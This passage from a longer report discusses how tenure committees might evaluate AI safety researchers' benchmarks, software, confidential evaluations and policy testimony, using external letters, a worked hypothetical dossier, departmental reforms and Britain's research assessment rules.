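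Narrative CVs also take time to write and review. In a pilot at the University of Glasgow, reviewers reported spending up to two days on eight of them, and early-career researchers reported spending two days converting their own CVs to the format. At the slowest reviewers' pace, a college committee with 12 candidates would need three days for the CVs alone.

Another objection is that narrative CVs reward good writing. In *Is the narrative CV dead already?*, Ellis (2026) argued that they favour people with experience of grant applications and self-promotion, and that applicants can now use AI to write the prose with almost no effort. AI might narrow the gap between good and bad writers, but it would also make a polished account weaker evidence. In *Writing and reviewing narrative CVs*, Frith, Hutton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 academics from under-represented groups and studied whether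 the language of these CVs influences reviewers.

An annotated CV is shorter and easier to check. Stanford's School of Medicine, which bars publication statistics from promotion files, lets candidates add brief notes to ordinary CV entries. *Highlighting Candidates' Use of Practices to Enhance Research Rigor and Reproducibility*, from the Stanford Program on Research Rigor and Reproducibility, suggests links to data, code, analysis plans and peer review reports, and recommends that the candidate's separate statement cover documented reuse and independent checks of results. Chodacki and Lieggi have promoted a similar CV template, with notes on how others have reused datasets and software.

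The entry for the invented 14-author benchmark might read: "Data and code public. Designed the scoring rule and wrote 120 of 600 tasks. Two outside groups have reproduced the main result; one company reports its score in a system card." A committee member could check all of it in under an hour. Nobody appears to have tested whether such notes change tenure decisions, but they take so little time to write that a candidate loses almost nothing by adding them.

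## Judging the file: external letters and the committee

An annotated CV can show a committee who used a benchmark and what the candidate did, but not how good the benchmark is. Most readers rely on external letters for that. Under the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Communication #9* (2025), committees above the department generally judge how well the department has made its case rather than evaluate individual works. The letters are a large part of that case, so if software counts under the department's criteria but the letter writers discuss only papers, the college committee may never seriously consider the software.

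### How departments choose the writers

The department and the candidate usually each draw up a list of possible letter writers. Illinois requires at least five letters and asks candidates for four to eight names. It approaches no more than two or three of them and takes most writers from its own list. Candidates may also name one or two people they consider biased, though the department can still ask them. Lehigh University shows candidates both lists but doesn't tell them whom it asked. An AI safety candidate should use these few nominations on people who can judge the benchmark or tool, because the department can probably find experts on the papers without help.

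External letter writers must be independent of the candidate. The University of Arizona (2025) doesn't count a letter as independent if its writer has co-authored an article, abstract or grant proposal with the candidate in the past five years. Humanity's Last Exam has nearly 1,000 co-authors, so under a literal reading of this rule, none of them could write an independent letter for a chemist who contributed one question to it.

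Lehigh makes an exception for papers with very many authors. Illinois will accept a co-author of a paper with more than five authors as a letter writer, but only if the long author list has severely limited the choice of experts. Illinois rejects the argument that the only people who can judge a candidate belong to a tiny community in which everyone has a conflict of interest, because it expects research worthy of tenure to have reached more people. Safety researchers who publish mainly with the same few groups may find this standard hard to meet.

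Many of the people who know most about AI safety work at companies, government institutes and non-profit organisations. Amato and colleagues recommended four or five letters for promotion, because the number that some universities demand had become an "untenable" burden, and urged universities to accept at least some from researchers in government and industry. University rules differ widely on this:

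- At the University of Texas' *D.10 Selecting External Reviewers* page, the rule is that a department may ask an industry expert for a letter, but the letter doesn't count towards the required five.
- At Temple University in Philadelphia, Epps (2017), in *Addendum to Presidential Guidelines for the Review of Tenure and Promotion*, asked for seven letters and allowed up to two from outside academia.
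- Illinois requires two of the five to come from outside academia if the candidate chooses its Public Engagement Research Option, which is meant for records with many products such as policy reports. Candidates must choose it at least two years before they submit their materials, and they still need traditional publications.

One reason to prefer professors, given in an older university policy reprinted in the Association of Research Libraries' *SPEC Kit 293*, is that those at similar universities are more likely to share the university's standards for tenure and to understand the candidate's working conditions. A company engineer may be the best judge of whether a software library works, but may have no idea how much an assistant professor with three courses to teach can reasonably produce. A department can ask the engineer about the library and the professors about how much to expect from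 the candidate.

### What the writers are asked, and what they do

The request letter is the department's main chance to influence how letter writers judge unusual work. Illinois requires neutral wording, so a chair can't ask for help making a case, but the university recommends asking writers to consider "all forms of scholarly production". Lehigh sends writers the department's guidelines with the candidate's work. Amato and colleagues wanted departments to send artifacts as well as papers, with any data needed to reproduce the results, because some artifacts are so complex that experts learn more from watching them run than from reading about them.

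Many universities also ask questions that encourage writers to resort to counting. *External Review Letters in Promotion and Tenure* (Cervato, Bilen-Green and colleagues, 2024) analysed 75 templates that American doctoral universities use to request letters. Of the 52 templates from universities with the highest research activity, 42 included a request to compare the candidate with other scholars. About a third of all the templates included a question about whether the candidate would earn tenure at the writer's own institution.

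A busy letter writer who is asked to compare candidates will probably compare their papers, because those are easiest to compare. Asking whether the candidate would get tenure at the writer's university does more damage, because it invites writers to apply their own university's rules. Suppose a department that credits software as research asks this of a professor whose university doesn't. The professor can truthfully answer that the candidate would be denied tenure there, and the committee then reads a negative verdict based on a rule its own department has rejected. Cervato and colleagues recommended asking writers to avoid both judgements.

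Letter writers' habits also persist because nobody corrects them. Eric Goldman wrote in Inside Higher Ed that he had never received guidance on writing a tenure letter, or meaningful feedback from a committee that read one. Steven Goodman, a professor at Stanford's medical school, told the National Academies workshop on researcher assessment that letters often rely on conventional metrics, and that this ties each university to the standards of its peers.

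The letters may not be very reliable evidence. In *External review letters in academic promotion and tenure decisions*, Madera, Spitzmueller and colleagues (2024) coded 995 letters about 195 candidates at one research university. They found that the features of the language associated with committee votes had more to do with who wrote the letter than with the candidate. According to UC Merced's *New Study Suggests Chance Plays a Bigger Role Than One Might Think* (2024), the prestige of the writer's institution and the writer's gender mattered more to how favourable a letter was than the quality of the candidate's research did.

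The study measured research quality largely through publications and citations, so a weak link between those numbers and the letters could mean that writers were doing their job and noticing things the numbers don't measure. But that wouldn't explain why the writer's gender or employer would matter.

Letters may also have become too kind to be useful. *Promotion Letters*, an article based on its author's experience rather than on data, describes them as now overwhelmingly positive. If so, committees will look for small signs of doubt, and a writer who praises the papers warmly but gives a benchmark one polite sentence may unintentionally hurt the candidate.

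### When the writer's employer built the model

The best-informed industry expert on a candidate's red-teaming may work for the company whose model the candidate tested. Suppose a professor finds that a new model helps users plan cyberattacks, and the department asks one of the company's researchers for a letter. The researcher may resent the finding, or own shares that lost value because of it. If the professor had found the model safe, the company would gain from the professor's good reputation, so the researcher's praise would be suspect too. A researcher at a rival company has the opposite interests.

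University rules on reviewers' independence tend to focus on ties to the candidate. *Summary of Reviewers and Arm's Length* (2026), a checklist from Dell Med, the University of Texas at Austin's medical school, gives examples such as close friends, recent collaborators, former supervisors and people who took the same graduate programme at the same time. None concerns an employer's stake in the work. Illinois's rule is broader because it also excludes reviewers who can't be objective "for other reasons", but a chair would still have to think of an employer's stake as one of those reasons.

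Before choosing letter writers, the chair should ask the candidate which companies' models appear in the dossier. The chair can then ask each potential writer about jobs, consulting, research funding and shares connected with those companies or their competitors. Professors should answer too, since some take money from AI companies. Someone at a model's developer can still confirm what the candidate did, while an expert at a university or government institute judges the quality of the work. A company researcher could write one of the main letters if the department asks only about work in which the company has no stake.

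Sometimes a conflict emerges after the letter arrives. The University of Oregon's *External Review Letters* page tells reviewers that if a letter writer is too close to the candidate, they should keep the letter in the dossier, mark it as disqualified and ignore it. A department could treat a company's letter the same way, but committee members who have read a damaging letter can't easily forget it.

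### Publication statistics at Stanford's medical school

At the Stanford School of Medicine, the use of publication statistics has survived a formal ban. Goodman told the National Academies workshop that candidates for promotion there aren't supposed to cite these statistics, and that the school removes any it finds. Senior professors instead write summaries that discuss one or two significant papers. But referees don't typically follow the school's approach, and some departments still use the statistics to decide whom to put forward.

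In those cases, numbers helped select the candidate even though the file that the school's committee reads leaves them out. A candidate with few papers and an excellent dataset might never reach the committee. It is unclear how common the problem is, because Goodman's description is one insider's account and he added that nobody had checked across the school whether departments' criteria match its principles.

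HHMI, the biomedical funder that assesses preprints, goes further by replacing journal names with article identifiers in its internal reviews. It also makes the final decisions about its own scientists. Stanford can control what goes into the file more easily than what departments and referees have already concluded.

### Five questions for an unfamiliar work

A committee that doesn't want to judge a benchmark or a policy report by counting can use several published standards. Glassick's six standards and Shulman's three tests apply to almost any scholarship. For work with communities, the University of Iowa looks separately at process, product and impact, and the University of Oklahoma lists eight characteristics, including preparation, rigour and ethical responsibility. The questions below draw on these standards, in an order that a committee can follow in a meeting.

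1. What was new when the work came out? For a benchmark, this might be a concept that nobody had measured before. For a policy document, it is the analysis that the author hadn't already published. If nothing was new, the committee can stop here and consider service credit.
2. Who could check it, and did anyone? This covers Shulman's test of appraisal and Glassick's standard of appropriate methods. The committee should also look at how the candidate responded to criticism, which is part of what Glassick means by reflective critique.
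3. What did the candidate do? Illinois lets candidates request a letter from a teammate on each major project. The letter describes the candidate's part and doesn't evaluate it, so a junior colleague can write it.
4. Who used it, and why? A named group that chose the tool over two alternatives is better evidence than a download count.
5. What would be missing without it? If another team released a nearly identical benchmark a month later, the answer may be very little. If three published studies could not have happened without the tool, the answer is those three studies.

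Use comes fourth so that the committee judges the idea before learning how popular the work became. For a similar reason, Cervato and colleagues advised committee members to read the candidate's file before the external letters. At Illinois, the professors who write the department's own evaluation of the research must do so without consulting the letters.

The department could also put these questions to the letter writers. UC Merced reports that the researchers who studied 995 letters suggested more specific questions and a standard structure for the answers. Their evidence comes from job interviews, where structure helps predict later performance, so it may not fully apply to letters. Specific questions would at least make it harder for a writer to ignore the software.

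### Ruth Hallam's dossier under two rules

Suppose that Ruth Hallam, the hypothetical computer scientist who testified to a state senate committee in 2029, comes up for tenure in 2031. Everything in her dossier is invented, and so is her department's standard. The department expects good teaching, good service and excellent research, which it takes to mean 12 refereed papers or work of equal weight. Hallam's teaching is good, and she submits the following work:

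- **Papers:** nine refereed papers, including the study of six models that grew out of her testimony.
- **Benchmark:** a test of whether AI agents admit their own mistakes, described in a tenth refereed paper. Hallam designed the scoring, and two companies report their results on it.
- **Tool:** open-source software that reruns an agent's failed task with one step changed, to find out which step caused the failure. It has no paper, but three outside groups have published studies that depended on it.
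- **Confidential evaluation:** six weeks of testing an unreleased model. The company confirms that Hallam designed one of the four tests, but won't let anyone else read the report.
- **Testimony:** the state senate statement with five pages of new analysis, and a later appearance before a committee of Congress to explain the benchmark.

The benchmark does well on all five questions, but its paper has already earned credit for the idea and the results. The tool also does well. Its method was new, one letter writer ran it and reproduced a published result, a teammate confirms that Hallam designed it, and three studies would not exist without it. The committee judges the tool worth two papers.

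The confidential evaluation fails at the second question. The analysis in the first testimony was new, but Hallam's later paper contains a better version, so the committee doesn't credit the analysis twice. The second testimony contained nothing new.

| Work | If artifacts are research | If artifacts are service |
|---|---|---|
| Nine papers | 9 | 9 |
| Benchmark and its paper | 1 | 1 |
| Tool | 2 | Service |
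| Confidential evaluation | Service | Service |
| Two testimonies | Service | Service |
| Total towards 12 | 12 | 10 |

Hallam meets the research standard under the first rule and misses it by two papers under the second. The two rules classify only her tool differently. The benchmark counts as research under both because it has a refereed paper, and the policy and confidential work count as service under both. If the tool is her only artifact without a paper, the choice of rule changes the result only when she has 10 or 11 refereed papers, since 12 papers meet the standard without the tool and nine fall short even with it.

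If NeurIPS had rejected the benchmark paper and no other venue had taken it, Hallam would have nine refereed papers. Under the first rule, the committee could ask experts to review the benchmark itself and give it as much weight as the missing paper. Under the second rule, she would be three papers short. A service rule most hurts candidates who build things and don't publish papers about them.

How many papers the committee counts the tool as matters as much as the heading it goes under. If the tool counted as one paper instead of two, Hallam would have 11 and fall short under both rules. She would also fall short if the department credited the tool as research but still required 12 actual papers, because she reaches 12 only by counting the tool.

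The heading would matter less under a more flexible standard. Illinois lets somewhat greater strength in one area make up for less in another, as long as the research is strong enough. A department with that policy could decide that Hallam's exceptional service outweighs a gap of two papers, but a cautious committee could just as easily decide that it doesn't.

The letters could still cancel the benefit of the more favourable rule. Suppose two of Hallam's five letter writers explain why the tool is original, while the other three never mention it and compare her with colleagues who have 15 papers. The college committee would then see that her department counts the tool as two papers, although three experts apparently give it no value. Illinois requires the department head to address negative comments in the letters. Hallam's head could explain that the three writers assessed only the papers,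 and that the writer who tested the tool thought highly of it. If the head says nothing, the committee will probably side with the majority.

### Whether close reading takes too long

At the National Academies workshop, Goodman asked how committees would find time to review work in more depth if they stopped counting papers. Keith Yamamoto of the University of California, San Francisco, suggested replacing broadly representative committees with "small groups of experts" in the subject.

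As a rough illustration, suppose a college committee of 12 reviews 12 candidates, each of whom submits five works that take two hours each to read or test. If every member studies everything, the committee spends 1,440 hours. If three experts study each candidate's work, they spend 360 hours. If all 12 members only count publications, at ten minutes per candidate, they spend 24 hours. Expert panels would therefore take a quarter as long as full reading, but 15 times as long as counting.

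The panel spends a total of 30 hours on each candidate. That is a modest amount of time for a decision that may commit the university to employing someone for 30 years, but the panel members are professors with classes to teach, and they get little credit for committee work.

Counting papers also has advantages besides speed. David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine challenged the workshop's preference for quality over quantity, arguing that publishing more papers can let more people take part in science. A count is also harder to skew in a friend's favour than an opinion about originality. But counts become less informative as papers become easier to produce, and Amato and colleagues thought that counting may have encouraged predatory journals, groups of authors who approve each other's papers, and submissions written largely by AI.

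Small panels are a particular problem in AI safety because a university may have only one or two other professors in the field, and they may be the candidate's collaborators. Outside experts would have to come from the same small group that writes the letters. Specialists may also share their field's blind spots, whereas a historian on a broad committee might ask why the field needed another benchmark. At the workshop, Rich Carter of Oregon State University described a project that is building a searchable database of reviewers with the National Academy of Inventors. The project focuses on innovation and entrepreneurship, so the database may list few people who can judge a safety evaluation.

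Universities can use both kinds of committee. At Illinois, professors in the department evaluate the research, usually emphasizing at least two works, and broader committees then review the whole case. If three readers each spent two hours on each of two works, they would need a combined 12 hours per candidate, or 144 hours for all 12 candidates.

Reading two works by every candidate would be fairer than reading closely only when the result might change the decision. Selective reading would save more time, but unusual work would get careful scrutiny while weak papers passed unread. The committee could spend any extra hours on items such as Hallam's tool, where the whole case depends on a judgement that three of the five letter writers never made.

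## Rewriting the criteria, and whether new rules change decisions

The fictional Ruth Hallam's case depended on whether her department classed software as research or service. Many real departments have no rule on this. *Ten simple rules for recognizing data and software contributions* (Puebla, Ascoli and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of 57 research-intensive universities in the United States and Canada, 37 mentioned software in their promotion and tenure documents and only 9 mentioned data. These universities appear to belong to the sample of 129 that Alperin and colleagues studied. If so, the documents date from 2017 or earlier, and some rules have probably changed.

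Mentioning data and software in committee guidelines isn't worth much by itself. Puebla and colleagues think that the guidelines tend to refer to these outputs in general terms, and that the number and prestige of a candidate's journal articles nearly always outweigh them.

### Six steps for a department

The steps below follow the advice of Puebla and colleagues, extended from data and software to the other things AI safety academics produce.

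1. Name the outputs. The criteria, job advertisements and CV template should all mention benchmarks, datasets, software, evaluations and policy analysis. A professor who answered such an advertisement can later cite it as proof of what the department wanted.
2. Put each output under a heading and say what it can replace. Puebla and colleagues blamed the division between scholarship and service for much of the disadvantage to data and software, but they offered "no 'simple rule'" for weighing these outputs against others. The department has to supply that itself.
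3. State the evidence required. Candidates should explain in prose what their work made possible and how they checked its quality, then add citation or download counts and name the source of each. If they can't release something because of privacy or possible misuse, they should say why and describe any part they were able to share.
4. Brief the letter writers. The request should ask for comments on the data and software specifically, and explain that the university regards them as important contributions. Three of Hallam's five letter writers might then have looked at her tool.
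5. Choose and train the committee. At least one member needs the expertise to judge these outputs, even if that person comes from another university, and one named member should have the job of assessing them. For training, the members could each rate the same old dossier and then discuss where they disagreed.
6. Review the results after a few years, with comments from candidates as well as committee members.

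For Hallam's department, which expects 12 papers or work of equal weight, the new rule might read:

> Benchmarks, datasets, software, evaluations and policy analysis count as research if they contain a new idea, method or finding that outside experts can assess. They may replace up to four of the 12 papers. Routine maintenance, and advice without new analysis, count as service. Candidates with 12 papers do not need any of these outputs.

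The limit of four is arbitrary, and another department might reasonably choose two or six. But without a fixed number, every committee would have to argue about the limit for every candidate.

Departments can borrow some of the wording from tools developed by Make Data Count, an initiative that creates standard measures of data use, and HELIOS Open, a group of universities that promotes open scholarship. Their *Data evaluation in academia* (2025) contains sample policy language, a CV template and guidance for committees and outside reviewers. According to Holmes (2026), in *Making Data Count*, the tools also include case studies and are designed for universities to adapt to different disciplines. Since the tools deal mainly with data and other open outputs, a department would have to write its own language for confidential evaluations and testimony.

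The same group's *Institutional Data Evaluation and Assessment (IDEA) Maturity Model* (2026) helps a university work out which of four phases it has reached, from "Initial" to "Optimizing". A university in the "Established" phase has formal practices that may still vary between departments. The model is for self-assessment, and a university shouldn't use its phase to claim that it treats candidates better than other universities do. Chodacki and Lieggi, who belong to the group, suggested starting with a small change in one willing department, because lasting change "seldom follows top-down advice".

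When tenure criteria call for counts, candidates have a reason to inflate them. Puebla and colleagues recommended download figures that leave out bots and repeated clicks. This filtering removes accidental inflation, but a determined candidate could probably get round it, as Shen and Sood did on PyPI with scripted downloads that looked human. Reformers can fairly answer that people also game publication and citation counts. A department can limit the damage by relying mainly on named uses of the work.

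### Why some reformers oppose a fourth heading

A department could avoid the argument over research and service by creating a new heading, such as "public impact" or "digital scholarship". Rich Carter of Oregon State University advised against this at the National Academies workshop. Carter helps lead Promotion & Tenure – Innovation & Entrepreneurship (PTIE), a movement that wants universities to credit inventions and new companies. PTIE recommends putting such work under teaching, research or service instead of in "a fourth bucket".

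Work under a new heading may not earn the rating that decides a tenure case, as at Colorado Springs. The new heading can also become an obligation, since a committee that expects work under each of three headings may soon expect it under a fourth. An online participant at the workshop said people in the Netherlands call this the "five-legged sheep" problem.

Steven Goodman of Stanford replied that university leaders must present the new criteria as "all the different ways you can succeed" and make clear that nobody has to do everything. Michael Dougherty, who chaired the psychology department at the University of Maryland, said his department had written this into its guidelines. But Elizabeth Gadd of Loughborough University, then a vice-chair of the reform coalition CoARA, warned that institutions tend to add new criteria without removing old ones. Kiana Aran of the University of California,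 San Diego, had noticed the same thing at the workshop, where she kept hearing about "a lot more responsibilities".

A department can keep to a new rule without the rule changing its decisions. Suppose Hallam's department promises that a tool can replace two papers, and the next three candidates arrive with 12 papers and a tool each. Nobody has broken the promise, but a fourth candidate with 10 papers and a tool will look weak beside them. The department can check for this by recording how many papers successful candidates had. If everyone who earned tenure with a tool also had 12 papers, tools have not replaced any papers in practice.

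Gadd also questioned whether good practices deserve a reward. She compared open science and research integrity to washing one's hands, which people should do anyway, with consequences if they don't. A department could apply this to software by giving credit for a tool's new idea and expecting candidates to release its code where that is safe. Candidates would then have at least one fewer thing to promote.

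A fourth heading might still work if achievement under it could earn the highest rating and reduce what the committee expected under the other headings. Most departments can't make that change alone because the university sets the headings, but they can usually decide what counts as research in their own field.

### The rise in promotions at Worcester

The most impressive figures in favor of reform come from Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) in Massachusetts. Laurie Leshin told the workshop that on her first day as its president, a survey showed that none of the women on the faculty were satisfied with the promotion process. The institute spent four years redesigning its criteria around Boyer's kinds of scholarship and the three tests derived from Shulman. It also added a requirement that scholarship have an impact beyond the institution. Leshin reported that about three times as many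 professors, and six times as many women, earned promotion in the three years after the change as in the three years before. Women received 55 percent of the later promotions.

By a rough calculation from Leshin's figures, men's promotions also rose, though much less than women's. If total promotions had risen from 20 to 60 (invented numbers that match Leshin's proportions), women's promotions would have risen from five or six to 33, and men's from about 14 to 27.

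The comparison counts promotions but not applicants, so it can't show that committees became more willing to promote people. If 40 people had applied in the first period and 120 in the second, half would have succeeded both times. The increase might still be a good result, because the old criteria may have discouraged strong candidates from applying. But some professors may have postponed applying during the four-year redesign to take advantage of the new rules, which would lower the first figure and raise the second. A large group of professors hired in the same year could have a similar effect.

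The figures also don't separate tenure decisions from later promotions or show what kind of work the successful candidates submitted. Some may have succeeded with software or community projects that the old rules would have ignored, while others may have had enough papers under either set of rules.

Opponents of reform could cite the same threefold rise as proof that standards fell. Leshin said the aim was to "broaden the bar" without lowering it, and the requirement of outside impact is demanding. The rise in promotions is consistent with either explanation. To find out whether standards fell, WPI could remove the dates and outcomes from dossiers from both periods and ask outside experts to assess their quality. A university planning a similar reform could introduce it in some departments a few years before others, then compare success rates and the quality of the dossiers.

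### Five years of persuasion at Maryland

Maryland's psychology department adopted new criteria in April 2022 and dropped citation counts and journal impact factors (the average number of citations a journal's articles receive). The criteria emphasise openness, rigour and benefit to society instead. Chodacki and Lieggi also cite Maryland for adding data and software to departmental review rubrics.

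Writing the policy took less time than persuading people to accept it, according to *University of Maryland Department of Psychology* (2024), a case study from the Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). Dougherty began in 2017 with weekly emails about research assessment. The most helpful step was showing colleagues data that prestigious journals don't necessarily publish better research. He then formed a working group of one assistant, one associate and one full professor, and chose people who weren't entirely convinced. The group edited Dougherty's draft and discussed it in open calls with the faculty. In the final round of review, assistant professors made their recommendations first, associate professors built on these, and full professors commented last.

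The university's administrators supported the change throughout, while some professors resisted giving up the impact factor. By the end, Dougherty said "It was not a hard sell", according to SPARC's *The University of Maryland Department of Psychology Leads the Way* (2022). University leaders at the meeting Palissery described also agreed that professors need to lead reform, with visible support from senior leadership. If a chair simply announced new criteria, the written rules would change, but the chair would lack colleagues willing to apply them.

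Neither account of the Maryland reform reports promotion outcomes, and it is too early to know the most informative ones. The department began using the criteria in autumn 2022, and an assistant professor who started then would normally come up for tenure in 2027 or 2028. Every candidate before that will have spent part of their probation under the 2006 rules.

AI safety departments should consider who would lose out before copying Maryland's ban on citation counts. Impact factors describe a journal, so dropping them doesn't hurt a candidate who built a good benchmark, but citations to the benchmark may be that candidate's best evidence. Puebla and colleagues wanted candidates to report citations of data and software alongside a written account of their importance. A sensible compromise would be to ban raw totals but accept a sample of citing papers that shows how many used the work.

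### Software and datasets in Britain's research assessment

Britain has tested on a national scale whether universities submit software and datasets once the rules allow it. The country's four funding bodies use an assessment called the Research Excellence Framework (REF) to distribute about £2 billion a year to universities. It took place in 2014 and 2021, and 157 institutions took part in the second round, according to REF 2021's *Submissions data*. Expert panels grade the research of departments or similar units rather than individual professors, so the results are only indirect evidence about promotion.

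Software and datasets have long been eligible, but universities rarely submit them. A table on Contracts Finder, the British government's procurement site, gives figures by subject that appear to come from the 2014 round. Of the 7,651 outputs that computer science departments submitted, 5,551 were journal articles, 1,898 were conference papers and 10 were "non-text" outputs. The non-text category includes software and datasets, but also exhibitions, devices and confidential reports, so at most 10 of the outputs were programs or datasets.

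Seven years later, the overall pattern was similar. The University of Bristol's *Improving how non-traditionally submitted research outputs are evaluated* reports that scholarly publications made up 97.6 percent of everything submitted in 2021. The other 2.4 percent includes artistic work, so software and datasets must have made up an even smaller share.

The Bristol researchers blamed universities' doubts that panels would judge such work fairly. Money depends on the grades, and an article is the safer choice. The rules also limit how many outputs a department submits, and if two overlap heavily, the panel credits the shared material only once. A department with both a benchmark and a paper about it therefore loses little by submitting only the paper. The low numbers show that universities avoid submitting software and datasets, but not that panels mark them down.

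To study how people judge unfamiliar outputs, the Bristol team and colleagues at Southampton asked participants at a 2025 festival to rate artifacts, databases, software and exhibitions by the REF's criteria while thinking aloud. In 68 recorded observations, participants relied heavily on the written description and used inconsistent clues to quality, including the institution's prestige, links to traditional publications and download figures. They were not real panel members, and people who attend a festival about neglected research outputs probably value such outputs more than most academics do. If even they used prestige and downloads to judge quality, a tenure committee is likely to as well.

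The team recommended a standard template for the description, a limit of 500 words instead of 300, and panels organised by type of output. A department could adopt the template immediately and ask every candidate who submits a tool to describe the problem, the new idea and the evidence of quality in the same order.

### The rules for 2029

The next assessment has a submission deadline of 24 November 2028, and results will follow in December 2029. Under REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), whose final version appeared in November 2026, a department's overall result has three parts:

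| Part | Weight | What the panels assess |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to knowledge and understanding | 55% | Research outputs |
| Engagement and impact | 25% | Case studies of benefits outside academia |
| Strategy, people and research environment | 20% | Statements by the university and the department |

The REF 2029 guidance on outputs (2025), as updated in January 2026, lists software and code, datasets, policy summaries and reports among the eligible types, and panels may not rank one type above another. Departments submit an average of 2.5 outputs for each full-time researcher, with no minimum for any individual. A department with 20 full-time researchers would therefore submit 50 outputs, and could include one excellent dataset from a colleague and nothing else by that person, or leave the colleague out altogether.

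The definition of research also includes the "creation, development and maintenance" of a discipline's intellectual infrastructure, for example through contributions to major research databases. A British panel might therefore credit some of the maintenance that the Computing Research Association classes as service. The definition excludes routine testing of materials, components and processes, and a panel could easily apply the same reasoning to a professor who runs a standard safety benchmark on every new AI model.

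The organisers of REF 2029 had planned for panels to grade how well each submission reflected the variety of research and outputs in the department, which would have given universities a reason to include more software. In December 2025, they replaced this with a written statement that panels will read but not score directly. Departments can still submit software, but they have less to gain from it than under the earlier plan.

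The 2029 rules also respond to concerns that universities game the system by "importing" researchers along with their finished work. A university must now normally have employed an author when the output appeared or while the research was under way. The organisers can correct such problems between rounds, but a tenure committee can't, because a mistaken decision can last for an entire career.

### How impact case studies credit policy influence

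The REF gives more credit to policy work than most tenure rules do. It defines impact as an effect, change or benefit beyond academia, including in public policy. Imperial College London's *Engagement and impact* explains that panels judge how many and what kinds of people benefited, and how much difference the work made to them. The impact must result from research done at the university, so general advice doesn't qualify, however useful.

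If Hallam worked in Britain, her department could write a case study about the senators' amendment. The case study would need to connect the amendment to her research and show what changed for AI companies or the public. But she testified in March 2029, and the current round covers only impacts up to 31 July 2028, so the department would have to wait for the next round.

For 2029, the organisers removed a requirement that the research behind a case study reach at least the second of four quality levels. They wanted to save universities the effort of proving that the research met this standard and to widen the range of impacts. The change also makes a case study weaker evidence of scholarly quality, so a promotion committee would have to judge that quality separately.

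This system gives universities a financial reason to value policy work. The University of Oxford's *What we mean by policy engagement* tells researchers that such work can produce material for case studies, and that departments need to maximise their income from sources that include the REF. But a department can earn money from a professor's case study and still base promotions on papers. Individual recognition is limited, although contributors' names can now appear in the public database of case studies, according to slides from REF 2029 (2026), and a candidate for promotion could cite that entry.

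Universities have been slow to update their own rules. Drawing on a 2023 survey, UKRN (2024), a British network that promotes reliable research, reported that many institutional policies on rewarding open research were at an early stage. By then, British universities had been through two national assessments that accepted software and datasets.

### DORA, CoARA and the problem of moving first

The Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, is one of two international agreements that try to get institutions to change together. Its 18 recommendations urge institutions to look beyond journal metrics and consider the value of all research outputs. More than 20,000 people and organisations have signed it. DORA's *A Practical Guide to Implementing RRA at RPOs* (2025) advises universities on carrying out the reforms.

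The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of an agreement that European organisations began drafting in 2022. Those who sign it agree to rely mainly on expert judgement and to stop using impact factors and similar measures inappropriately. Gadd told the National Academies workshop that the agreement had nearly 900 signatories and the coalition close to 800 members in October 2025. Members must write an action plan and report on it within five years, so an organisation that joined in late 2022 has until late 2027.

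Gadd took the numbers as a sign of appetite for change. They are poor evidence about promotions, because a university can sign DORA, rewrite its policy and still have referees who count papers. Stanford's medical school still had such referees after it banned publication statistics. Universities that sign may also have been reforming already. A useful study would compare the success of candidates with substantial software or datasets, before and after signing, at universities that signed and at similar ones that didn't. Maryland's experience suggests that DORA has a more modest benefit. Dougherty drew on its principles when he rewrote the criteria there, and a chair can cite an international declaration to persuade doubtful colleagues.

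Juan Pablo Alperin, who led the survey of North American tenure documents, told SPARC that a single institution is "still too small of a unit" to change how everyone behaves. Its professors need letters from people elsewhere, and they may want jobs there too. University rankings also reward publication statistics. An assistant professor who relies on a new rule bears most of the risk of going first, rather than the university that wrote it. If Hallam had trusted a rule that her tool could replace two papers, and then had to move for family reasons before the tenure vote, she would be applying with 10 papers to departments that expect 12.

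Reformers reply that academics may be waiting for each other unnecessarily. Alperin's project found that academics believe their colleagues care more about prestige than they do. Maliniak and colleagues suspected a similar misperception about policy work in international relations. If academics are misjudging each other, a published rule can start to correct the mistake, and Alperin thought each new rule makes the next one easier. Goodman added that change often begins with groups at the edge of a network, which have fewer ties to hold them back.

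Departments that want to follow already have some help. HIBAR Research Alliance's *Toolkit for aligning values in promotion and tenure* builds on Maryland's experience, and participants at the meeting Palissery described suggested a shared database of promotion documents and reform examples. The database would be more useful if it also showed how many people submitted a benchmark, tool or policy analysis in place of papers, and how many of them were promoted. An assistant professor deciding whether to spend two years on a tool could learn more from those figures than from a statement of principles. Several departments could pool their figures before publishing them to protect candidates' privacy.
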